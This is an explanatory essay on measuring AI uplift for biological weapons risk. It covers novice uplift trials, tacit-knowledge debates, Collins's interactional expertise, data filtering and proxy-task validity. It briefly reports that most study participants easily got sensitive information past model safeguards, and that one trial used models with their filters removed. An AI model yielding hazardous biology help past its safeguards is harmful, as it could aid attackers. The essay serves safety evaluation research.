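None of the cited evidence passed both tests. The critic thought the best of it was a statement from Anthropic, whose outside experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. The company judged that models without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but might become a real danger within two to three years. Anthropic published this judgement without the supporting data. A survey of the risks called it an open question whether chatbots were better than search engines at teaching dangerous subjects. In the most cited experiment, students without graduate training in science questioned chatbots about how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave worrying answers, but no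 comparison group had tried to find the same information with a search engine. A second experiment by the same team, published while the critic was writing, had the same flaw.

The critic also observed that Open Philanthropy had funded many of the people and organisations involved. The critic wrote that either the missing comparison groups were an unfortunate oversight or the funder had got the conclusion it wanted, though the truth might lie in between. Commenters answered that Open Philanthropy had also funded research that reached the opposite conclusion about AI. Others objected that the critic had misdescribed the policy paper by Seger and colleagues, which concentrated on forthcoming models and did not call for a ban on existing ones. The critic conceded that the post should have paid more attention to this distinction, but maintained that the paper blurred it by recommending action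 soon based on claims about the distant future.

One of the researchers behind the second experiment accepted the main criticism, agreeing that a search-engine group would have made the study more rigorous and that, without one, it did not show that current models increased the risk. The researcher still believed that future models would increase it, because they would act less like a library and more like a cheap expert tutor.

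A SecureBio employee offered a different defence, arguing that specialists had based their views partly on evidence they could not share, so anyone who judged the case only by the published evidence would find it weak.

Specialists who claim to have secret evidence of a danger may well be telling the truth, but their claim gives other people little reason to change their minds, because sincere specialists might say the same thing if they were mistaken. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain danger is real. Specialists would claim to have secret evidence 90% of the time if it were real and, because people misread evidence and copy one another, 60% of the time if it were not. The claim should raise the outsider's estimate to only about 27%. Suppose also that the evidence is ten times as likely to turn up if the danger is real. A specialist who started at 20% and saw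 the evidence should then reach about 71%. Both have reasoned correctly, so neither has grounds to call the other unreasonable.

The SecureBio employee conceded that a specialist who has misread a secret example is still wrong. The critic replied that any organisation seeking laws based on secret information must be above reproach in its reasoning and funding, and should pay trusted opponents to work with it. The employee was not sure that secret evidence was so unusual, since governments often base laws about spying and nuclear secrets on what intelligence agencies know. But those agencies have official overseers, which private research groups usually lack.

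Secrecy also explained less than its defenders suggested. A study with a comparison group produces two success rates, and publishing them would not help anyone build a weapon. The second experiment's team had already omitted most of the dangerous details from its paper, and thought it might still be able to run the comparison later.

### The dispute since 2023

*Public Safety*, a 2024 assessment by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, agreed with the critic about the evidence at the time. It found that no current model offered uplift over information on the internet, and that designing a weapon might not be the hardest part of obtaining one. It left open whether future models would change this.

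Both the models and the experiments have improved a great deal since 2023. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities made the comparison that had been missing then, between people with AI models (from 2025) and people with only the internet. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people without scientific backgrounds switched between the two conditions from one task to the next. The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. Almost 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information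 past the models' safeguards.

That meets the substitution test for problems people can solve at a computer, but not the blocker test, because nobody in the study had to make anything work in a laboratory. A separate laboratory trial with models from 2025 found no significant overall benefit. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments have put too much weight on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that this may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case suggests that difficult work doesn't always need a trained chemist, but success with an explosive is weak evidence about viruses.

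The specialists of 2023 were therefore right that later models would give novices more help than a search engine could, but their critic was also right that the published studies had not shown this. The experiment that settled the point did not require the public to trust secret evidence, and researchers could have run a simpler version in 2023.

Developers now act on the concern before they know whether it is justified. Transformer reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 with stronger protections, although the company was unsure how far uplift in tests carried over to the real world. Anthropic attributed part of its uncertainty to restricted information, which left it with "a limited understanding of the threat actors".

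The relevant comparison between models is also changing. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the company's first model with downloadable weights, compares how often it refuses or deflects harmful requests with the rates for other downloadable models. But users can remove such safeguards, and if attackers can already download one capable model, the added danger of another depends on how much better it is. Some researchers have also made it easier for outsiders to show that they are wrong. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen, which readers can compare with events without seeing any secret evidence.

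### Not reading and not discussing

Most of the problems described here come from avoiding all discussion of how an attack might happen, not from avoiding detailed harm information. Suppose the health ministry's analyst read every restricted file on laboratory methods but couldn't discuss any of what she read. Her own estimate might improve, but nobody else could tell whether it had or correct her mistakes. Newcomers would have to take her word, and engineers and economists would still not know what problem she wanted them to solve.

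Now suppose she reads nothing about methods but may talk freely about who might attack, what they would have to do and where most of them would fail. She could compare risks, and outsiders could challenge her reasoning. But she would still depend on someone else for some facts, such as whether a supposedly difficult step really stops most people who try it. If that person were wrong, she might never find out. This is the main drawback of not reading the details, and it is much larger for some jobs than for others. A DNA screener, for example, needs the actual sequences or a tool that contains them.

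The difficult cases are discussions of the hardest steps. The guidance for newcomers allows them to discuss scenarios but not to point out specific weak spots, which excludes the information most needed to estimate AI risk. But a specialist can often answer the critic's second test, whether the main obstacle is knowledge, materials, equipment or practical skill, without explaining how to get past it. That answer would help the analyst a great deal, because a model that only answers questions will change little if the main obstacle is materials. If it is practical skill, she needs to know whether a model can teach it.

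## Can someone understand a field without practising it?

The health ministry's analyst has never worked in a virology laboratory, and a month is too short to learn. To find out whether a lack of practical skill stops most attackers, she has to ask people who have that skill, and then decide whether to believe them. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, argue that an outsider can learn to do this well without ever doing the work. But they say it takes years of conversation with practitioners, and that reading is a poor substitute.

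### Talking like an insider

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. A virologist who grows viruses and publishes the results has it. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field as its practitioners do, without being able to do the work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, accept that nobody learns a practical skill by talking about it. But in their view, a person can learn from cyclists everything cyclists can say about cycling, and with it gain an understanding good enough for technical judgements.

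Many institutions already depend on people who understand work they don't practise. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, mentions project managers, who choose between technologies they don't work on themselves, and peer reviewers, who have rarely done exactly the work they are judging. He sat in on high-level meetings at the US National Science Foundation and noticed that the members discussed the results of other people's calculations but did none themselves. Within a field, each specialist masters only one or two practical jobs and relies on conversation to fit them together with everyone else's, so an outsider who can talk fluently about the field is not much worse off.

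Collins and Evans propose a "strong interactional hypothesis", which holds that someone with the most interactional expertise possible would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They call this a bold conjecture, meant to provoke experiments, and say it may be wrong.

Collins developed the idea while studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time caused by events such as collisions between stars. He first interviewed them in 1972. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years going to nearly all their conferences and workshops, and talked physics with them over coffee and meals. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), he says he handled these conversations pretty well, although he couldn't do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper.

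Collins doubts that he could have learned gravitational-wave physics by reading. In 1996 Joe Weber, whose earlier claims to have found gravitational waves had caused a long controversy, published a paper linking them to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider, the work looked as if it might win a Nobel prize. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber's colleagues no longer took him seriously. Nearly twenty years later the paper still passed the automatic screening of a large preprint server. An analyst who learns biology from journals has the same problem, because she can recognise an alarming result but can't tell when specialists ignore it.

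Collins and Evans also reprint part of an argument from 2000 that shows what Collins had gained from all the conversation. Barry Barish, who directed the LIGO detector project, told him that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced background noise to the level LIGO needed. LIGO's arms would be four kilometres long, and the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. A lay reader can follow this reasoning, and it sounds decisive. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the configuration planned for the full machine. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could introduce new noise, though he expected a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental problem. In notes for his readers, Collins invited them to guess his question before reading on. Those who couldn't had less expertise than he did, even if his clear explanation had made them feel they knew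 as much.

### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with a version of the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence. A judge from a particular group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and answers naturally, and one who pretends to belong. If the judge can't tell them apart, the pretender has learned to talk like a member. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues found that judges couldn't distinguish full members from people who had spent enough time in the group's conversation, and that people who hadn't were easier to spot.

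Collins then took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to a second physicist in the field. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they couldn't tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

The trial was small, with one outsider, one physicist for comparison and nine judges. If the two judges who made a choice had guessed at random, both would have picked Collins one time in four, so the result depends on the seven who couldn't decide. The rules were fair for a test of conversation, but they also helped Collins. They excluded the questions he was most likely to fail, which were mathematical or personal, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The organisers also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

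Collins ran a more elaborate version in 2015, after he had drifted away from the field. Nine people answered eight questions. Markers who didn't know who had written each answer scored it from one ("does not know" the physics) to four ("knows" it), so the highest possible total was 32.

| Who answered | Average marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average marks from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Average marks from two other social scientists |
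|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |

The physicists put Collins close to their own colleagues and well above scientists in neighbouring subjects. One of those scientists had attended seminars on gravitational waves for years and read papers on them for review committees, but still did only a little better than the social scientists. A doctorate in a neighbouring subject may therefore give an employer little evidence that someone understands the relevant step of a biological threat model.

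The last column should worry the ministry more, because social scientists with no background in the subject thought everyone sounded about equally knowledgeable. A minister who listens to two confident advisers, one of whom knows too little about the subject, is in the same position.

Collins also found that his own expertise was fading. He marked the physicists down for their answers on why a future detector should go underground, then learned after many inquiries that his own answer was wrong, though it had been correct ten years earlier. He could fix an error like that with a few emails, but he also no longer knew whom to trust. Of 45 people who emailed about a possible detection over two days in 2015, he roughly knew 20, and he thought he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. An AI risk assessor who leaves the laboratory, or stops talking to people who work in one, should expect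 the same decline.

### The case for practice

Philosophers have objected that people who only talk about an activity understand it shallowly. Hubert Dreyfus, known for his critique of artificial intelligence, held that full understanding requires bodily engagement. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Evan Selinger adds that people need bodies to acquire language, and challenges Collins to show how a disembodied being could become fluent in anything. Collins concedes that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he thought, but replies that Selinger's argument requires only a vestigial body, far less than a person needs to play tennis or build a detector.

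Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins who had later worked with Dreyfus, made a more practical objection with Lima in 2016. They said there was not a single example of anyone acquiring this expertise through talk alone. Even Collins had visited the detectors and seen the physicists at work.

Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, reply that a community needs people who play tennis to create a language for it, but an individual who has never held a racket can learn that language from the players. They also doubt that visiting detectors taught Collins any physics. A visitor sees concrete covers and long tubes wrapped in yellow insulation. At a detector in Tokyo, Collins's host told him that they could shake the tube without affecting the readings, which ruled out one suspected source of noise. Collins later persuaded LIGO's project manager, who had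 not shaken the tube, just by describing this. Collins can't remember whether he shook it himself, and it made no difference to the manager.

Collins and Evans's best evidence comes from people who had been blind since early childhood. Blind participants pretended to be sighted while sighted judges questioned them, and sighted participants later pretended to be blind. Blind participants passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted participants passed as blind 13% of the time. The theory predicts this gap because blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, who seldom spend much time talking with blind people. When one judge asked how accurately a person could see where a tennis ball had landed, the blind participant replied that tennis players are usually badly placed to judge, and that even a line judge couldn't see a gap of one millimetre. Collins and Evans were surprised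 that their hypothesis held, since they had set up the experiment to find out where it failed.

This is good evidence that a person can talk sensibly about an experience without having had it. It is weaker evidence against Dreyfus, because the game is played in writing. If practitioners know something they can't put into words, both they and the pretenders will leave it out, and the judge will see no difference between them. That gap matters for the analyst because she has to estimate how often people fail at a step, and the reason they fail may be something practitioners find hard to explain.

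### Why written methods fail

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge by remarking that we know more than we can tell. In the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2013), the historian of science Michael Dennis illustrates it with the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers on it, but other laboratories often couldn't build one until they hired someone who had worked there.

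In the same issue, Kathleen Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013) describes a biological case. In 2002 virologists at Stony Brook, in New York, made poliovirus from commercially available materials, without using any part of a natural virus. Their paper alarmed politicians, who thought terrorists might copy the work. According to Vogel, the materials were fairly easy to obtain, but the team struggled with one preparation until its members learned to recognise by eye and feel when it was ready. Others had the written method and free access to the materials, but still failed because they lacked this skill. Even virologists who specialise in polio found the skill hard to learn.

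The article refers readers to Vogel's own book for the details and does not give the number of failed attempts, how long people kept trying or how skilled they were. Those facts would matter a great deal to an estimate, because a step that takes an experienced virologist a week to get right is a smaller obstacle than one that takes her a year.

Experienced practitioners can also misjudge how difficult a task is. Vogel cites David Gooding's finding that scientists stop noticing a skill once it becomes routine and leave it out of their accounts. Often the skill comes to light only when an outsider asks questions. An analyst who asks good questions may therefore learn something a virologist wouldn't think to tell her.

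Theoretical knowledge can mislead people too. Dennis reports that theorists at the start of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, wrongly expected the job to be very simple once they had the raw materials. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, whose designers could read everything the first, Los Alamos, had written down. Their first two tests failed, partly because they had insisted on trying something new. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a weapons programme, but makes it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on.

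### Revolution or evolution?

Vogel contrasts two ways of forecasting the biological threat, both presented at a workshop in London in 2012. Gerald Epstein, of the US Department of Homeland Security, described what Vogel calls the "biotech revolution" model, which focuses on things that spread easily, such as published knowledge, equipment and materials. Under this model, the threat should grow fast because states and terrorists will readily use these things as they become cheaper and more widely available.

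The sociologist Paul Martin presented the alternative, which Vogel calls the "biotech evolution" model. It also takes account of training, teamwork, management and local conditions, and predicts slower and less regular progress. In the case studies behind it, successful biotechnology innovations typically took 35 years to become useful.

Vogel prefers the evolution model. She points out that American intelligence agencies had responded to the threat mainly by recruiting more technical experts, when they also needed people who study how laboratories work. But the history of commercial products may be a poor guide to weapons, because a company needs a product that is safe, reliable and profitable, while an attacker may need something to work only once.

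Under the revolution model, the analyst would ask what an attacker can buy and read, while under the evolution model she would ask who would have to work together, how long they would need to train and how often similar teams have failed. She could ask these questions without reading any laboratory methods, although the people answering her would need to have used some.

### How AI and automation change the picture

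Estimates of how hard a step is can go out of date, because tacit know-how can later be built into equipment. When scientists began using PCR, a technique for copying DNA, each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and Dennis notes that a user now only needs training on the machine.

AI may also erode the barrier by supplying advice that nobody had written down. Brent and McKelvey, who in 2025 criticized relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier, judged that three AI models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through making poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Vogel thought a similar feat depended heavily on practice. But Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote, not whether a novice could act on it. The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant overall benefit to novices, although models'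 advice has since improved.

Language models are also an awkward case for Collins's theory. In 2016 he described fluent speech by computers as a distant dream. Models now outscore most virologists on tests of laboratory troubleshooting, though they have never worked in a laboratory. Their scores support his view that language can convey a great deal about practice. Yet models learn largely from written text, which he thought a poor substitute for conversation. If reading huge amounts of text is enough to learn practical know-how, written sources contain more of it than Vogel's example suggests. Otherwise, the tests must be missing something, and high scores exaggerate how much a model can teach a beginner.

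### What a procedure tells its reader

Reading a procedure doesn't teach an analyst to carry it out, or to judge reliably how hard that would be. Suppose she reads twelve steps that all look routine and gives a novice a 95% chance of completing each. She would expect the novice to finish about 54% of the time. If one of those steps depends on a knack that only one novice in twenty has, the true figure is under 3%, and she may not be able to tell from the written steps which one it is. She could also overestimate the difficulty of a technique because she doesn't know that a machine now does most of it.

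She would learn more by asking trainers where newcomers go wrong, how many give up, and what changed when a new machine or model arrived. Their answers would be closer to what she needs than a set of instructions, and much of what they told her would be safer to write down.

Collins never built a detector, but he spent years in highly technical conversation, and the same amount of technical conversation among specialists in dangerous pathogens would include plenty of detailed harm information. His work suggests that people can understand a field without practising it, but it doesn't show that they can do so without learning the details. The analyst could reduce the risk by talking to people who do similar work with harmless organisms, as long as those people know whether the same difficulties arise with dangerous ones.

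### The Nth Country Experiment

People with enough general competence may also work out the dangerous details. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California wanted to know whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear bomb using only unclassified information. It hired three new physics PhDs who, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), had little or no experience of nuclear physics. The project ran until April 1967.

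The three worked part-time and produced a workable design in about three years, according to a State Department notice published by the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents. Later articles based on interviews with them reported that the device, if built and tested, would have been as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Nobody built the bomb designed in the Nth Country Experiment. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, stresses that a design on paper is far from a bomb, which requires scarce material and difficult, dangerous manufacturing. Physics may also suit this kind of work unusually well, because a designer can get a long way with theory and calculation. A biologist who works out a method in theory still has to test whether it works in living cells.

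Even so, the government classified the document that the physicists produced without any secret information. When the US Energy Department released part of the project's report in 1995, it withheld the whole list of publications the physicists had read, although every item was unclassified. According to the National Security Archive, the department also removed specific conclusions about how feasible the design was. The list was sensitive because it would have saved somebody else the search, which makes it much like what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

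A rule against reading restricted files would not have kept these three away from hazardous detail. If the ministry employs able biologists and asks them which steps of an attack are hardest, some of them will start to see ways around those steps. The ministry needs a policy on what they write down and whom they tell, as well as what they read.

### Models trained without the hazardous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what else language models lose when hazardous material is removed from their training data. They trained some models on a large collection of text and others on the same collection with material related to dangerous biology filtered out. The filtered models did about as well as the others on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, but scored close to chance on questions about hazard-related biology.

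These results are limited evidence about whether an analyst could likewise skip the dangerous material and lose nothing else. The models were small, with about seven billion adjustable numbers each, and much weaker than the leading systems of the time. A more capable model might reconstruct some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, as the three physicists did from ordinary physics. Human learning is also different, because an analyst who notices a gap in her knowledge can ask somebody about it. And the tests measured the models' knowledge of hazardous biology but not their ability to judge how likely an attack was, which is the part of the analyst's work that the missing details might affect.

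## Can danger be measured with harmless tasks?

The health ministry's analyst needs to know whether an AI model helps people past the steps where most attacks would fail. Testing this directly would mean asking volunteers to make a biological weapon, with and without the model, and counting how many succeed. No researcher could do that lawfully or ethically, so, as Bengio and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, the field relies on proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks chosen because they need skills similar to those of dangerous ones.

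### Building a proxy

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI helps people forge banknotes. She lists the skills a forger needs, such as matching colours, choosing paper and setting up a printer. She then chooses a harmless job that needs the same skills, copying an old concert ticket. She gives this job to 200 beginners, half of them with an AI model and half with only the internet. If 40 people with the model produce a convincing ticket and only 20 without it do, she argues that AI would help forgers too.

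That argument can go wrong in either direction. Banknotes have watermarks, which concert tickets lack. If watermarks defeat nearly all forgers and the model can't help with them, the ticket experiment overstates the danger. If the model is excellent at watermarks, the experiment understates it. To choose a good proxy, the researcher has to know that watermarks are the hardest step, and in biology, specialists hesitate to share that kind of information. Her volunteers don't need that information, and a reader can understand the two success rates without it, but the reader can't judge whether the ticket was a sensible choice.

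### The Virology Capabilities Test

The simplest proxies are written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to solve practical problems in virology laboratories. To get any credit for a question, the person or model must mark every true statement in a set and no false ones.

This rule makes the scores look lower than they would on an ordinary exam. Zhang and colleagues' comparison group of human virologists averaged 22.2%. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. If every question had five statements, and people judged each one independently, someone who was right about 74% of the statements would get 22% of the questions right (0.74^5 ≈ 0.22). The last column below applies the same calculation to other scores.

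| Who answered | Questions fully correct | Statements judged correctly, if each question had five |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5.1% | about 55% |
| Virologists without AI | 22.2% | about 74% |
| Novices with AI models from 2025 | 27.7% | about 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra alone, in late 2026 | about 61% | about 91% |

On these assumptions, novices with only the internet did little better than tossing a coin. The virologists knew a lot, and novices with AI did slightly better than the virologists. The newest model's lead is large on either measure, but it looks less like a threefold advantage in knowledge once we account for the scoring rule.

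### Novices at a computer

The Virology Capabilities Test was one of eight sets of problems in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Their headline figure is that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but its confidence interval is for an odds ratio, so it multiplies the odds of a correct answer, not the accuracy. A person who is right 5% of the time has odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. This fits the study's report that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers, but still got more than four in five wrong.

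The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the tests, including one about human pathogens, where they scored 41.3% and the experts scored 31.0%. The experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. Part of the novices' advantage may have come from having more time, since they had plenty and the experts had a time limit.

AI made no clear difference on one set, a long virology design problem. Novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. Everyone who attempted the problem received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that novices therefore had to read rather than search for information. The result is uncertain because some models refused to help and the instructions accidentally left out a required section. But if the explanation is right, one well-chosen document helped novices about as much as the best AI models of 2025. That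 would support the specialists who worry about collecting scattered public facts in one place.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. In molecular biology, they scored 49.2% alone, nearly twice as much as the novices using them. Many participants tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred more tended to do better. When participants said they were completely certain, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%.

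The researchers who collected the data didn't have the answers to the unpublished questions. This was meant to protect the study from bias, but it also shows that people can run such an experiment with less exposure to harmful information than its question-writers need.

### Novices in a laboratory

Good advice on a screen may not help someone who can't carry it out. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* introduces the largest and longest in-person trial to test this, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Two earlier laboratory trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had only eight and ten participants.

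The trial recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects, so the group was better educated than most of the public. After everyone had a four-hour lesson on using AI, a random draw assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

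Participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers told them what to achieve, but they had to find a method themselves, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work without human help. They could try as often as they liked. Two couriers collected samples and mixed those from both groups, so the people who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

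The trial had three core tasks, one of which was cell culture, or growing cells and keeping them alive. Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three as their main measure.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

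AI made no detectable difference to the main measure, but the gap in cell culture may reflect a real benefit. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear by chance about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just over the conventional limit of 5%. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figure was 2.5%. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, and four independent tests have about a one-in-five chance of producing at least one result this strong by luck. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit more likely.

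Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, although they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so these results aren't independent evidence.

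As the weeks went by, participants with access to AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe.

The trial also showed that specialists had misjudged which steps are hard. They had expected many novices to fail at cell culture because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. The other two core tasks proved much harder than expected. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) likewise warns against treating inexperience as a security measure, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. An analyst can learn from these findings without reading a method for making anything dangerous.

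### Nine finishers

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, and a trial with so few successes can easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. At the planned rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

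The trial does not show that AI was no help, because it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the share of people who finished from 6.6% to about 12.4%, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising the share to about 17.5%, the trial would have missed the effect 27% of the time.

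The trial did limit how large the benefit could plausibly have been. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should decide in advance what size of effect would be worrying, such as a fivefold increase, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. On the core tasks, the number finishing with AI was 0.79 times the number expected from the internet group's rate, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A fivefold increase is well outside that range, so the trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't have an effect that large, at least on these tasks. A twofold increase remains possible, and might be worrying if many people were trying.

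### Bad advice

The novices may have had low success rates because they were clumsy or because they carefully followed the wrong procedure. To find out which, Rodriguez and colleagues read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The task started with a planning problem that people could solve at a computer and finished with work by hand.

In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them appeared to have chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. But many had requested several alternatives that included the right materials. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method, which left only 29 with a plan that could have worked.

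| What the analysis assumes | People with a workable plan | People who succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who requested the right materials used them | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| Only the notebooks show what people used | 29 | 12 | 41% |

Some of the people with bad plans would probably have failed at the practical work anyway, so 41% may be too high a success rate for the whole group. If it did apply to all 60, good advice would have raised successes from 12 to about 25. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial's main result may therefore reflect the limits of 2025 models more than a lasting barrier of practical skill.

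This discovery depended on people who could recognise a wrong plan. They could also publish what they found, because the task was harmless.

### When a proxy predicts the real thing

In most trials, researchers assume without testing that their harmless task resembles the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing this assumption with a task-similarity index. In their example, experts describe each task with 18 numbers between 0 and 1. These cover the thinking involved, the fields of knowledge, the resources needed and features of the risk, such as how easily others could detect the activity. A formula turns the numbers for any two tasks into a similarity score.

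Researchers would then measure how much AI helps with many pairs of tasks, and check whether the result for one task predicts the result for its partner. They would extend the predictions to less similar tasks only if the predictions worked for similar ones.

As a kitchen example of the predictive test, suppose researchers want to predict how much AI helps beginners with four difficult projects: brewing beer, making cheese, curing ham and baking croissants. They first test people on four simpler projects and base their predictions on the results.

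| Project | Predicted effect of AI on success | Actual effect | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 2 times | 1 time (no change) | 1 |
| Cheese | 2 times | 2 times | 0 |
| Ham | 2 times | 3 times | 1 |
| Croissants | 4 times | 4 times | 0 |

The squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average effect, 2.5, for every project would have given a total of 5. The predictions removed three-fifths of that error, so their R² is 0.6 (1 − 2/5). The kitchen proxies would pass the threshold that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, which is an R² above 0.25 on tasks that the researchers didn't use to build their predictions.

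The threshold is modest, because a proxy can meet it and still leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The proposal's appendix gives an even lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. A safety decision could depend on which threshold a company adopted.

The other numbers are placeholders too. In a worked example, Vaccaro and colleagues give a proxy a similarity score of 0.78 and calculate an 88% chance that it is valid, using values they assumed for illustration. With those values, a proxy with a similarity score of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The similarity formula also needs repair, since a task compared with itself can get a score other than 1. Vaccaro and colleagues say the details need testing with experts and real data.

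Even with better numbers, researchers can only check whether results on one harmless task predict results on another. They can't check those predictions against a biological attack, so they have to assume that a pattern found among safe tasks also holds for dangerous ones. That assumption is more believable if the pattern has held across many different safe tasks, especially where the researchers expected it to fail.

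The index could still help people who avoid the details. A few specialists who know a dangerous task could rate it, and others could use the ratings to criticise a company's choice of proxy without learning how to do the task. The ratings would need some protection, because a public list of which attacks need the least skill or equipment would help an attacker choose one.

Even trials that use nearly the same task can give different results. In several trials listed by Vaccaro and colleagues, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons, then divided the average score of those with AI by the average score of those without. The trial published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1. In a later trial of the same kind, that model's ratio was 1.5, and the difference from the comparison group was no longer statistically significant. Treating a single ratio as a property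 of the model is therefore misleading.

Ratios are also unreliable when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without AI and one person succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign of a new capability and give it the closest scrutiny. In a trial where only nine people finished, it could just as easily be one person's luck. Reporting the two success rates alongside the ratio would let readers see the difference.

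### Testing newer models

Laboratory trials go out of date quickly. In five lessons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial reports that four new frontier models came out while participants were still working. The trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, but developers usually have only a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

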